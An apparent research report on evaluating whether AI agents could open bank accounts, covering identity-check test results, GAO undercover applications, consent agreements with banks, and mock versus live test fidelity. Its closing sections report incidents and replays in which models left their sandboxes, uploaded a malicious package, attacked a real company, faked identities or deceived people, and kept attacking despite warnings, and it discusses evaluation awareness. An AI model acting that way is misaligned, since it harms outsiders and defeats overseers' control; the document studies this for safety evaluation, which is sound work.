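Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent gets past the document check 80% of the time, the selfie check 10% of the time and the human reviewer half the time. Out of 50 applications, about four would reach the reviewer and two would succeed. Four attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often the agent gets past the reviewer. With leg-ups, all 50 could reach that stage. The applications that needed help might differ from those that got there without it, so the evaluator should report the two groups separately.

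### Government tests of identity checks

Companies that sell identity checks have already let the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) test their products against deliberate attempts to fool them. DHS ran the tests at a laboratory in Maryland, first in a technology demonstration and then in a 2025 "rally", and published results under code names.

Document checks did worst. In the demonstration, 12 systems examined 1,000 genuine US state identity cards and 1,000 fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that DHS withheld the error rates to avoid helping fraudsters, though an official called them "quite large". DHS disclosed more about the 2025 rally, where only one of seven document systems met the minimum standards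 for both accepting genuine documents and rejecting fakes. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one system rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a genuine document.

Comparing a selfie with the photograph on a document worked better. The 2025 rally used 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 systems met every minimum standard. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that when an impostor was demographically similar to the real owner, the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher.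 Three systems failed to match genuine users more than half the time.

Liveness checks varied the most. In the demonstration, DHS brought together 660 people and carried out more than 1,200 attacks on 21 systems. Four systems stopped every attack, while one missed 88% of those that used a screen or a printout. In 2025, four of 18 systems met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. One of the four stopped every attack but wrongly rejected about 6% of genuine users.

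These figures do not measure how likely an agent is to get an account. DHS tested each check separately, and a fake document that passes one might still fail the bank's risk scoring or its comparison with outside records. The published results also do not cover AI agents.

An evaluator could add an agent to a test like this. The laboratory would supply the documents, the agent would fill in the forms and upload the files, and a group of people would do the same with identical documents. If the agent and the people succeeded equally often, success would depend on the quality of the documents, and the agent would have added only speed and scale.

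Evaluators also need a human comparison group for honest applicants. In the DHS demonstration, liveness systems that asked users to do something, such as move their head, wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of older people, and results also depended on the phone. If a consenting employee fails a bank's liveness check while an agent handles the rest of the application, the evaluator can't attribute the failure to the agent until the employee has tried without the agent.

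Working with a government laboratory also solves the legal problem of obtaining fake documents. The rally got its fake documents through a collaboration with a law enforcement laboratory at DHS, whose authorised work is exempt from the federal ban on making them. According to Microblink, a vendor that took part, the rally ran under a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a standard contract for joint research between a US federal laboratory and an outside organisation. An AI evaluator could ask for the same kind of contract.

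### Agents in payment pilots

Banks and payment firms have also started to let AI agents handle real payments. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots that check an agent's identity and its authority to act for a customer.

Visa is running a pilot with BILL and Billtrust, two companies that process business payments. An agent starts a payment for an invoice that the buyer has approved, Billtrust uses a Visa system to recognise and authenticate the agent, and BILL completes the payment. Another pilot involves J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, and the South Korean company Hyundai Card. A Hyundai Card agent managed the balance of a euro account in Frankfurt and could request currency exchanges when needed. A Kinexys agent checked each request against a digitally signed mandate, then carried it out, passed it to a person or refused it.

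Daly reports no test in which the customer's agent misbehaved. Extending the pilots to cover this would be fairly easy, because the mandate gives a clear standard. An evaluator could have the agent ask for a trade above its limit. The evaluator could also refuse one of the agent's requests and see whether it accepts the refusal, splits the trade into smaller ones or claims to have a person's approval. Both companies would know about the test, and the Kinexys side could refuse every improper trade before any money moved.

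Even this would cover only agents that identify themselves. An agent that had escaped its developer would probably apply as a human customer, and the ordinary fraud checks would have to catch it. Lev Brodsky, of the payments company FinteqHub, told Daly that these checks can also flag honest agents, for example when a purchase comes from a cloud server at 3 a.m. If banks respond by relaxing the checks for all software, they could make it easier for a rogue agent to sign up, a risk they should avoid if they relax them only for agents with verified credentials.

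Two Bank of England exercises cover other AI risks and would not show whether an agent could become a bank's customer. The Bank's 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyber incidents and disruption will include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also using simulations to study whether trading agents might all sell at once in a crisis, as CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reported in April 2026.

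### What a provider cannot permit

The ECB's framework says that a tested company's full consent "will mitigate many of the legal concerns", but a test of account opening raises several that a bank can't resolve alone.

A US bank has its own duty to identify its customers. If it agrees to a test with an invented applicant, it knows that the applicant does not exist. Because the evaluator has told the bank the truth, the test doesn't involve the deception that fraud law is concerned with, but the bank also can't claim it was fooled. If it opens a working account in the invented name anyway, it may break the identification rule.

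The simplest solution is for the bank to run all its checks, record whether it would have accepted the applicant, and stop before it opens an account. This loses little if the evaluator only wants to know whether the agent would be accepted. If the evaluator also wants to see what the agent does with money, the bank can verify the evaluator as a customer in the normal way and give the agent access to the evaluator's account. The rule also lets a bank's federal regulator exempt a bank or a type of account if the Treasury agrees. Getting an exemption would probably take too long for a single study, but it might suit a permanent testing programme.

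Credit bureaus are separate companies with their own legal duties. In the United States, a bureau may release someone's credit report only for purposes the law allows, including on that person's written instruction. An employee can therefore authorise a check of their own file, but neither the bank nor the evaluator can do so for a stranger whose Social Security number happens to match an invented one. For invented applicants, the bank should simulate the bureau's response, even though this makes the test less realistic.

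A bank issues cards under the card network's rules and can't waive them. Even if the agent buys only from a shop that has agreed to take part, the evaluator should ask the bank to clear the purchase with the network. The bank's identity vendor may also have to agree. The ECB recommends that companies write permission for testing into their contracts with technology suppliers, but a bank that hasn't done so can't assume the vendor consents.

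The bank can't consent to the test on behalf of its other customers. It can reduce the burden on them by sending test applications to reviewers at quiet times and deleting the test selfies before its software compares them with later applicants. If the evaluator wants to see real customers' data, for example to compare the agent's applications with genuine ones, privacy law applies whether or not the bank approves. Totals across customers are usually enough for that comparison.

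### What the agreement should contain

An agreement for a test of this kind should cover at least the following points:

- A person with authority to bind the bank signs it, and so does any vendor whose systems the agent will reach. Healy (2026), in *CREST publishes guidance on Threat-Led Penetration Testing for Financial Services*, says that a senior executive must be accountable for such a test, and the same should apply here.
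- It names the systems, the permitted actions, the dates, the model and its harness. It also lists every identity the agent may use and sets a maximum number of applications and a maximum amount of money.
- It says what happens if the agent succeeds, including whether the bank opens an account and who closes it.
- The bank and the evaluator can each stop the test without the other's approval. Any contact with a system outside the scope stops it automatically.
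- The control team can identify every test application. The bank keeps them out of credit files, shared fraud databases and the data it uses to improve its fraud software, and its lawyers decide in advance how to handle an application that would normally lead to a suspicious activity report.
- The evaluator learns which check stopped each application.
- If the agent does leave the agreed scope, the evaluator tells the bank within a fixed time, such as an hour. The agreement also says who informs any outsiders, who pays for the damage and what insurance covers it.
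- The AI developer may not train models on the bank's logs, and the evaluator deletes them by an agreed date.
- The bank can ask for a delay in publication while it repairs a weakness, and can keep its name and the details of its checks out of the report. It cannot suppress the result.
- The bank repairs what the test finds, and the evaluator runs the same test again afterwards.

Banks will want to keep the number of applications small, which limits what a test can show. If an agent fails 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Fifty applications might reveal a serious weakness, but they could not show that an agent making thousands of attempts would never get through.

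The publication terms are likely to cause the most argument. EU rules forbid testers to disclose results without authorisation, which is sensible when the results show how to get past a bank's controls. But the public has an interest in knowing whether a widely available model can open bank accounts. DHS found a reasonable compromise in 2025 by allowing error rates to be published without the vendors' names. An evaluator could similarly report how often the agent succeeded and at what stage it usually failed, without naming the bank or explaining how the agent got through.

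### Why a provider might refuse

Time and cost are the most obvious reasons. A CBEST assessment takes nine to 12 months on average. An EU test could last about 60 weeks if the bank used all the time allowed for the scope, the reports and the repair plan. The ECB does not expect companies to be tested too often. A test limited to the sign-up page should be much quicker, but lawyers, fraud specialists and the compliance department would still need to work on the agreement.

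A bank may also prefer not to have a weakness on record. Once it has a report showing that an agent got through the bank's selfie check, it will be under pressure to fix the problem quickly. Its regulator may ask to see the report, and customers who later lose money to fraud could use it in court. This is a bad reason to avoid looking for weaknesses, but lawyers do give such advice. A regulator could help by counting a prompt repair in the bank's favour.

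Confidentiality is a better reason. Fraud checks work partly because criminals don't know exactly what triggers them, and the logs an evaluator needs would reveal some of those triggers. The bank would be giving these logs to an organisation that builds AI models or works closely with one that does. Mondaq calls it a central challenge for a firm to decide how much of its own information to show a model, even one that is defending the firm. The bank could keep the logs on its own computers and let the evaluator's staff, but not the agent, read them there.

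Some banks may see little to gain from a partnership. They already deal with many human fraudsters, and a headline saying that an AI had opened an account with them would be embarrassing. The DHS tests suggest that anonymity can overcome this reluctance. Several vendors that did well in the 2025 rally revealed their code names and advertised their results, while those that did badly stayed anonymous. The published results still included the poor performers, so they did not make the industry as a whole look better than it was.

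An identity vendor is probably an easier first partner than a bank. Vendors have already taken part in government tests, and they can return a "verified" or "not verified" result without opening an account, moving money or requesting anyone's credit file. Such a test would leave out the bank's own risk score and reviewers, but it would test an agent against real document and liveness checks, which the vendors' test modes do not do.

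## What can controlled accounts and disclosed test identities show?

An evaluator can learn something from live services without negotiating a full test of a bank's defences. It can give an agent access to an account it already owns, or have the agent help a volunteer apply under their real name. It can also invent applicants, but then it has to decide whether to tell anyone at the service. The choice of method affects who is deceived and what the test measures.

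| Identity the agent uses | Who consents | Whom the test deceives | What it measures | What the evaluator must undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's own, on an existing account | The evaluator | Possibly the service, if the agent poses as a person | Logging in, moving money, the service's monitoring | Payments, shared logins, fraud flags on the account |
| A volunteer's | The volunteer, and ideally the service | Nobody, if the service knows about the agent | How identity checks treat an honest applicant | Any account opened, copies of the volunteer's data, entries in their credit file |
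| An invented person's, disclosed to nobody at the service | Nobody at the service | The whole service and its partners | Whether false details get through, including through staff mistakes | Records at the service and its partners, many of which the evaluator can't see |
| An invented person's, disclosed to a control team | The service | Ordinary staff | Whether false details get through the checks that the service agreed to include | Test applications, which the control team can find |

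### The evaluator's own account

In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox tried to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank in the UK with a computer-generated copy of his voice. Lloyds let customers identify themselves by phone with a spoken phrase. According to Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, the bank's system rejected the copy several times before accepting it. Cox, who had also entered a date of birth, then had access to his balance and a list of recent transactions.

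A mock service could not have shown this, because whoever builds an imitation voice check also decides how closely a voice has to match. Cox tested the standard that Lloyds had set for its customers. But one success after several failures, on one account, shows only that the attack was possible. Lloyds replied that it used several layers of security, had seen no such fraud against its customers, and had cut phone banking fraud significantly with voice checks. All of that could be true despite Cox's result. Voice-copying software and banks' defences have probably both changed a good deal since then.

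The test was fairly safe because Cox, who ran it, was the only customer at risk. Lloyds apparently had not agreed to it, and the bank's software wrongly classified the voice as a live customer's. Cox was already entitled to see all the information obtained, so the test would be hard to call fraud, though a bank might still freeze an account after several failed attempts.

To test an AI agent this way, an evaluator would open a business account honestly and give the agent the login. The evaluator could then see whether the bank challenges a login from a rented server, whether the agent can navigate the payment pages, and what the agent does when the bank blocks a transfer. The voice agent built by Fang and colleagues, which moved money through Bank of America, was probably tested in a similar way.

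Like many earlier evaluations, this test would start after the identity check. The age of the account also affects the result, because a bank has more reason to trust a company that has been a customer for five years than one that joined last week. A rogue agent would normally have a new account, so an evaluator should open one for the test rather than give the agent its existing payroll account.

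### Volunteers with real documents

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other federal agencies, wanted to know whether commercial identity checks worked equally well for everyone. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people. It is the largest relevant study with volunteers, though it did not involve AI agents. Each participant used their own phone to photograph their identity card and take a selfie for each of five vendors, in random order.

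Marmot, one of the vendors the paper refers to by code name, wrongly rejected 10.5% of these genuine applicants, Badger 14.3%, Wombat 14.6%, Dingo 15.8% and Hedgehog 53.1%. An evaluator who builds a mock identity check has to choose a single rejection rate, and before this study could not easily have guessed that commercial products' rejection rates differed by a factor of five.

GSA's volunteers went through the whole sequence in their own surroundings, while the Department of Homeland Security had tested each check separately in a laboratory. The GSA figures are therefore closer to what a customer experiences, but they are harder to explain because a rejection could come from a blurred photograph, the document check, the face comparison or the liveness check. Fatima and colleagues left identifying the causes to later work. They also excluded people who gave up partway, so the true failure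 rates may be higher.

These figures provide a baseline for tests of AI agents because they show how often the checks reject honest people. Suppose an agent fills in the forms for 100 volunteers, who take their own selfies, and the vendor rejects 15 of them. Four of the five vendors reject roughly that many people who apply without an agent, so this result at one of those four would not suggest that the vendor had detected the software.

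To reliably distinguish a 15% rejection rate from a 25% rate, an evaluator would need about 250 volunteers applying with the agent and another 250 applying without it. The evaluator would need fewer if each volunteer applied both ways in random order, much as GSA's volunteers tried every vendor. The choice of volunteers also matters, because Dingo rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than chance would explain. A test on a dozen of the evaluator's colleagues could therefore give a misleading result for reasons unrelated to the agent.

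Volunteers signed a consent form that an ethics board had approved. They also had to accept GSA's *Rules of Use*, which told them that several vendors would check their documents, compare their faces and test for liveness. Vendors had to delete the data within 24 hours of each transaction. A bank that opened an account could not have agreed to that, because it must keep a customer's identifying information for years. GSA could require it because its test ended with the vendor's result and nobody received an account.

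The vendors were less anonymous. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that a 2023 privacy assessment for the study names six companies, including TransUnion, Socure and Jumio. Readers still can't match a company to a code name, but a vendor that works with a public body should expect its participation to become known.

An evaluator could run a similar study at a bank, with volunteers who open real accounts. The consent form would have to explain that the bank might mistake the agent's behaviour for fraud and report the volunteer to a shared database. Employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer, so outside volunteers are a better choice. The study could show whether an agent can help an honest person open an account, but not whether it could get one for someone who doesn't exist.

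### Invented applicants and the government's auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, created 20 fictitious people and applied for subsidised insurance on their behalf through the federal health insurance marketplace (HealthCare.gov), without telling the marketplace. The marketplace sells private insurance plans, and the government subsidises many of them by paying the insurers directly.

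GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) gives the preliminary results. The marketplace approved all four applicants who sought cover for the end of 2024, and initially approved 19 of the 20 for 2025. GAO dropped the other application after its insurance broker stopped replying. The marketplace later cancelled one applicant's cover because GAO had not sent proof of citizenship, which left 18 with active insurance in September 2025. According to GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), the investigation was still under way in July 2026.

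A mock would have missed much of what happened with the 2024 applications. Two applicants failed the online identity check, as GAO expected, because the check asks questions based on a person's credit report and invented people don't have one. The marketplace cleared them after GAO submitted fictitious documents. For the two who applied through brokers, the software flagged the Social Security numbers as unverified, but the people handling the applications still submitted the applications. The marketplace also told one applicant that it had confirmed their income from documents that GAO had never sent.

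Someone building an imitation of the marketplace from its written rules would have made it ask for the missing documents and wait for them, and probably wouldn't have thought to make it confirm documents that didn't exist.

GAO warns that its results do not represent all applicants. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, 19 approvals would be consistent with a true approval rate of about 75%. The marketplace also differs from a bank because it let people start their insurance before their documents were due. Experienced investigators carried out the applicants' actions, so the test is not direct evidence of what an AI agent could do.

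It also led to subsidies of more than $10,000 a month for the 18 people, or over $120,000 a year at that rate. Brokers and call centre staff, none of whom had agreed to take part, spent time on customers who did not exist.

### Why a private evaluator can't copy GAO

GAO has a legal mandate that private evaluators lack. The federal statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Investigating the use of public money* directs the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to "investigate all matters related to the receipt, disbursement, and use of public money". That wording does not mention false identities, but according to GAO Office of Inspector General's *Financial Management* (2014), GAO's investigators are authorised to work undercover to find weaknesses in federally funded programmes. A prosecutor would struggle to argue that these investigators made a false document without lawful authority.

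A private evaluator using the same methods would be making imitation government documents and inventing Social Security numbers without such authority. The evaluator would also be lying to a federal agency, which is a separate crime. Hiring former investigators or following GAO's manual would not change this.

GAO's mandate covers public money, so it would not obviously allow GAO to apply for ordinary accounts at a private bank. GAO's tests also had a form of consent that an evaluator would lack at a bank. The marketplace's staff did not agree to the test, but Congress, which created the marketplace, pays for the subsidies and oversees the programme, asked for the investigation.

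A private evaluator can still copy the procedures of GAO's undercover team, which its leader described to Congress in *Investigative Operations* (Kutz, 2007). Before accepting a request, managers considered whether the test could injure anyone or harm a business. Investigators then wrote a plan that covered the legal issues and each step of the operation, and four senior people had to approve it. If the test revealed an immediate threat to public safety, the team had to stop and alert law enforcement. After the test, the team told the tested organisation what had happened and suggested fixes.

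GAO also tried to reverse the effects of its tests. Investigators posing as hurricane victims returned the relief cheques they received. When its fictitious charity was admitted to three workplace fundraising campaigns for federal employees, GAO withdrew it immediately so that nobody would donate. In another investigation, GAO repaid nine student loans taken out by undercover students, at a cost of about $27,000.

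### Who knows about the test

GAO calls a test a "red team" operation if it does not warn the agency and a "blue team" operation if it does. Kutz said GAO used the blue team approach to test agencies' computer systems, but argued that only unannounced tests give "irrefutable evidence" of how an agency copes under live conditions. Congress had asked about this because of concerns that Transportation Security Administration managers were warning airport screeners about covert tests. Screeners who expect a test will probably search bags more carefully, so the results will overstate how safe airports are on an ordinary day.

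A bank's fraud team could distort a test of an AI agent if it knows the test identities. Reviewers could reject applications because they recognize the names, and the staff who adjust the fraud software could add a rule that blocks those identities. The bank should therefore keep a record of any changes to its fraud rules during the test.

GSA's vendors knew they were taking part in a study of genuine applicants, so a vendor could have got a perfect score by accepting everyone. To prevent this, GSA added known fraudulent transactions at random times throughout the study. This is the closest published example here of a disclosed test identity, because the organisers knew which applicants were false and the vendors presumably didn't. Fatima and colleagues left these transactions out of their results, so the study doesn't show how many the vendors caught.

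Telling only a control team about the test avoids most of these problems, and banks already do this in authorised attacks on their systems. It still deceives ordinary staff, but the bank can reduce the deception by telling all staff that it sometimes runs such tests, without giving dates.

Staff may find out about the test despite efforts to keep it secret, so the evaluator should also look for signs that they have. One sign is a rise in the rate at which the bank turns away real customers. Suppose reviewers normally reject 3% of the applications they see, and the figure rises to 8% during the test. Someone may have warned them, although a wave of real fraud could have the same effect. The bank can provide these totals without revealing anything about individual customers.

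As with honest volunteers, the evaluator needs a comparison group, in this case people who apply with equally false details. An invented identity has no credit history, even when the test is disclosed. If the bank simulates the credit bureau's reply, the evaluator should include that in the reported result. For example, it could report that the agent got through in 10 of 50 applications when the simulated bureau confirmed the applicant's details.

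### Limits on money and actions

Whichever identity it uses, an evaluator needs limits that people will follow even when they are busy. GAO's own investigators did not always follow theirs. GAO's Inspector General examined undercover spending, mostly from 2012, and found ten card purchases that required an approved investigative plan. Investigators had made five of them before getting approval, one 50 days before. One investigator had let an unauthorised person use a card. About $7,000 had stayed in a bank account for more than a year after the investigations it was intended for had ended.

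The Inspector General found no fraud or waste, and the sums were small. But the investigators were trained, had written rules, and could make only a limited number of purchases in a day, whereas an agent could make the same mistakes much faster.

The simplest spending cap is the account balance. If the account holds $100 and has no overdraft or linked savings, the agent can't lose more than $100. The evaluator also needs a cap across all runs, since 20 agents with $100 each could lose $2,000. In response to its Inspector General, GAO planned to issue each card for a particular investigator and case, then cancel it when the case ended. An evaluator could do the same for each series of runs.

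Transfers should go only to other accounts that the evaluator owns. If the bank lets customers restrict who can receive payments, the evaluator should use that setting, because an agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt. Moving money back and forth between two accounts for no business reason can look like laundering, so the evaluator should tell both banks what it is doing. Keeping transfers between the evaluator's own accounts also limits what the test can show, because an agent that can move $20 between them may still be unable to find a seller of computing power who would accept its money.

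A person should approve each step that the evaluator can't easily reverse, such as submitting an application, uploading a document, sending a payment, accepting a contract or writing to someone outside the test. Reading a page or filling in a draft usually needs no approval. This leaves perhaps five or ten decisions in a run, few enough for a person to consider each one properly.

Requiring a supervisor's approval can affect the result. A code sent to a phone may expire after ten minutes, so an agent could fail only because its supervisor was slow to respond. Long pauses may also change the bank's risk score, since a provider can measure the pace of activity. The evaluator should have someone on duty throughout the run and record how long each approval took. If the supervisor blocks a false statement, the evaluator should count it separately from a refusal by the bank, because the agent was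 willing to make the statement but the bank never had a chance to check it.

For each run, the evaluator should record the identity, the service, the time, the details submitted and any other organisation that may have received them, which makes it much easier to correct records afterwards. The evaluator can then close the accounts, cancel the logins and ask each organisation to correct or delete what it holds. Volunteers should check their credit files and bank-screening records about a month later and again after six months, because some entries may take time to appear. If a volunteer finds a false entry, the evaluator should handle the dispute and pay for any loss, even if the study has ended.

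## How much closer to reality does each option bring a result?

Using a real service makes the most difference at the identity check, in human review and in the monitoring after an account opens. A good mock service can reproduce most of the other steps, and a test that a bank has approved can reproduce nearly everything an unannounced one can. The agent's belief that its actions have real effects is the hardest thing to reproduce, and even a live test may fail to create it.

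Fidelity is how closely a test reproduces the feature of the real service that decides the result, so it depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For a study of account opening, a mock bank with an accurate selfie check and an ugly home page has much higher fidelity than a perfect copy of a bank's website without the check.

### The parts of fidelity

The interface is the pages, forms and error messages the agent works through. It is the easiest part to copy, but a copy soon goes out of date because real websites keep changing.

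Automated risk scoring is much harder to reproduce, because a score depends on the bank's secret rules and on data about its other customers. An evaluator can write a rule that rejects applicants who type too fast, but can't easily find out whether any bank uses such a rule.

An evaluator can hire someone to play the human reviewer, but the actor probably hasn't spent years looking at forged documents and has no queue of other cases to get through. Many simulations use a language model instead. Anthropic points out that messages from its simulated people can read as if a language model wrote them, which gives the agent good reason to think the setting is fake.

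Real consequences include money leaving an account and goods arriving. A mock can lower the agent's balance after a purchase, which is enough for many questions. But it can't show how other parties would react. For example, a seller might refuse to deal with the agent, or a second bank might return a transfer.

Monitoring over time matters because a bank may open an account and freeze it two weeks later. A test that ended when the account opened would count it as a success.

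The last part is whether the model takes the setting to be real. Unlike the other parts, this depends on the agent as well as the service, so two agents may reach different conclusions about the same website.

| Option | Interface | Automated risk scoring | Human review | Real consequences | Monitoring over time | Model's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock service | As good as the evaluator's copy | Guesswork, because banks keep their rules secret | An actor or a language model | None outside the test | Quick to simulate, but with guessed rules | Doubtful, because small mistakes give it away |
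| Provider test mode | Close, because the provider builds it | Preset, random or missing | Missing | None | Mostly missing | Doubtful, because the test details are public |
| Controlled account | Real | Real for logins and payments, but not for an agent's application | Real, if the bank flags something | Real but small | Real, for a customer the bank has already verified | Better, because the service is real |
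| Disclosed test identity | Real | Real, except for outside records that the bank simulates | Real, if reviewers don't know | Few, if the bank stops before opening an account | Missing, if no account opens | Better, but the false identity may look like a test |
| Partnership | Real | Real, and the logs explain each refusal | Real, and the bank can send reviewers more cases | Real within agreed limits | Real, if the bank agrees to a long enough test | Better, but knowing about the permission may change what the agent does |
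| Unannounced live test | Real | Real, but the evaluator sees only the outcome | Real | Real, including for outsiders | Real until someone closes the account | Probably best, but not certain |

The disclosed test identity and partnership rows overlap, since a bank that accepts a test identity is already a partner. The partnership row covers a fuller agreement, in which the bank also shares its logs and lets the agent use an account that the evaluator opened honestly.

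An unannounced test adds little realism over a partnership with the bank. It shows how the credit bureau really responds to an invented applicant, and nobody at the bank can warn the reviewers. But the evaluator loses the bank's explanation of each refusal and, if the identity is false, probably commits a crime.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent has to fill in an application, confirm an email address and phone number, pass the identity check, make a first payment, and keep the account open through 30 days of monitoring. It passes these steps at rates of 0.9, 0.95, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. Each rate is conditional, so it covers only the attempts that passed all the earlier steps. The chance of completing the whole sequence is therefore:

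0.9 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.077

About 7.7% of attempts succeed. Suppose an evaluator builds a mock that accepts every identity document and never freezes an account. The pass rates at those two steps become 1, and the measured success rate rises to 77%, ten times too high. If the mock rejected every document instead, the measured rate would be zero.

The 77% is still useful if the evaluator describes it accurately, as the rate at which the agent would succeed if every identity check passed and the bank never froze an account. Readers can learn a good deal from it about the agent's skill, but nothing about the bank's defences.

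An evaluator with limited access to a real bank should use that access to test the step with the most uncertain result. If the true pass rate at the identity check were 0.4 rather than 0.2, the overall rate would double, whereas filling in every application perfectly would raise it only from 7.7% to 8.6%. Outsiders would also struggle to guess the identity check's pass rate, as the GSA study showed for honest applicants.

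Multiplying rates from separate tests can also give a wrong overall rate. Suppose the evaluator measures the last step on its own controlled accounts and finds that 90% survive 30 days. Using 0.9 in place of 0.5 gives an overall rate of 14%, nearly twice the true figure. The survival rates differ because the evaluator opened its accounts honestly, while the bank already had slight doubts about many of the accounts the agent opened and watched them more closely.

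An agent trying to open a bank account needs to succeed only once. With a 7.7% success rate per attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.923²⁰, or about 80%.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Banks share fraud databases, and identity vendors compare new selfies with earlier ones, so one failure can make the next application more likely to fail. In the extreme case, all 20 attempts use the same face and the vendor accepts or rejects it every time. The chance of at least one success then falls to about 20%, because the first result determines the rest.

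The agent might also do better over repeated attempts, by learning from each refusal or finding a bank with weaker checks. A mock that resets after every run misses both effects. Resetting is right for comparing two models fairly, but the evaluator should not use the result to predict what a persistent agent could achieve.

### How many attempts are enough?

If an agent fails all 20 of its complete attempts, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is below about 14%. For a true success rate of p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. Lowering the upper limit on the success rate to 5% takes about 59 failures in a row.

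The agent in the example gets an account in one of every 13 attempts, so it would fail all 20 attempts about one time in five. An evaluator could therefore honestly report no successes for it.

It would be useful to help the agent past the easy steps so that more attempts reach the identity check. An agent that passes this check 20% of the time has only about a 1% chance of failing it 20 times in a row. This calculation again assumes that the attempts are independent, and 20 applications using one volunteer's face at one bank provide much less evidence than 20 independent trials.

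Judging an agent's behaviour from a single run is riskier still. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

### Replaying the 2026 incidents

In a replay, researchers cut off the record of a run just before an important decision and let the model continue from there many times. They can also change what the model has seen, for example by adding evidence that a website is real. The researchers or another model supply the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reaches the internet. Replays show what caused a decision, which is very difficult to learn from a single live test.

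Anthropic replayed the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Just before the model committed to the plan, the researchers added signs that it was on the real internet. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%.

A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet worked much better. When the output included one, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

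Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In replays, being told about permission changed its behavior more than evidence that the company was real. It took some action against the company's website about 69% of the time, and adding a registration record for a long-established business barely changed this. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

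A bank's approval can make a test less realistic. An agent that has escaped its developer would not have the bank's permission, so an agent that knows it has permission may be more willing to act than an escaped one. But if the evaluator doesn't mention the permission, the agent may refuse to go on, and the evaluator will learn little about its skill. An evaluator could first run the test on a mock service, with and without mentioning the permission, to see how much difference it makes.

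Anthropic also built new simulations of a hacking exercise that the agent could not solve without going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

The newer models did these things only after describing the setting as simulated, which it was. Mythos 5 never did them while describing both the computers and the people as real, but in about a quarter of its harmful runs it described the computers as real and the people as bots or actors. These percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the model running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

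The newer models may be unsafe on real services, since they might wrongly call a real service a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. But 31% should not be treated as the chance that Opus 5 would deceive a real bank.

### The UK follow-up

In October 2026, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), its own study of the attempt to get malicious code into a GitHub project. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary saying or suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in three of 25 replays.

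In separate runs from the same summaries, the researchers questioned the model instead of letting it continue the task. It often said that continuing would harm a real person. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said this when asked, though the gap between answers and behaviour was smaller when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. An evaluator therefore can't ask an agent whether it would lie to a bank and rely on the answer.

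Kumari reports that in Anthropic's replays of the same incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 5 in 1%. These figures are hard to interpret because two kinds of awareness can bias them in opposite directions.

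A model that recognises a simulation may behave worse than it would in real life because nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra's output described the responses it received as fabricated in 89% of its runs, so its 32% may be too high. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than usual if the test appears to be about its conduct. Mythos 5's output mentioned the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs. The rate was much higher for Anthropic's later models, and the researchers could not tell whether those models had better values or were just better at spotting the test.

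The study also depended partly on simulated sign-up checks. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle. In one run, it gave up on creating a GitHub account because of a CAPTCHA, but the model running the simulation determined how hard that CAPTCHA was to pass. Weaker simulated checks might have raised the 60% figure, so even a test of an agent's willingness can depend on a guess about how hard it is to open an account.

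Checks like these can also make a setting more convincing. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 encountered bot protection on the registration page and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", but by its next action it had concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

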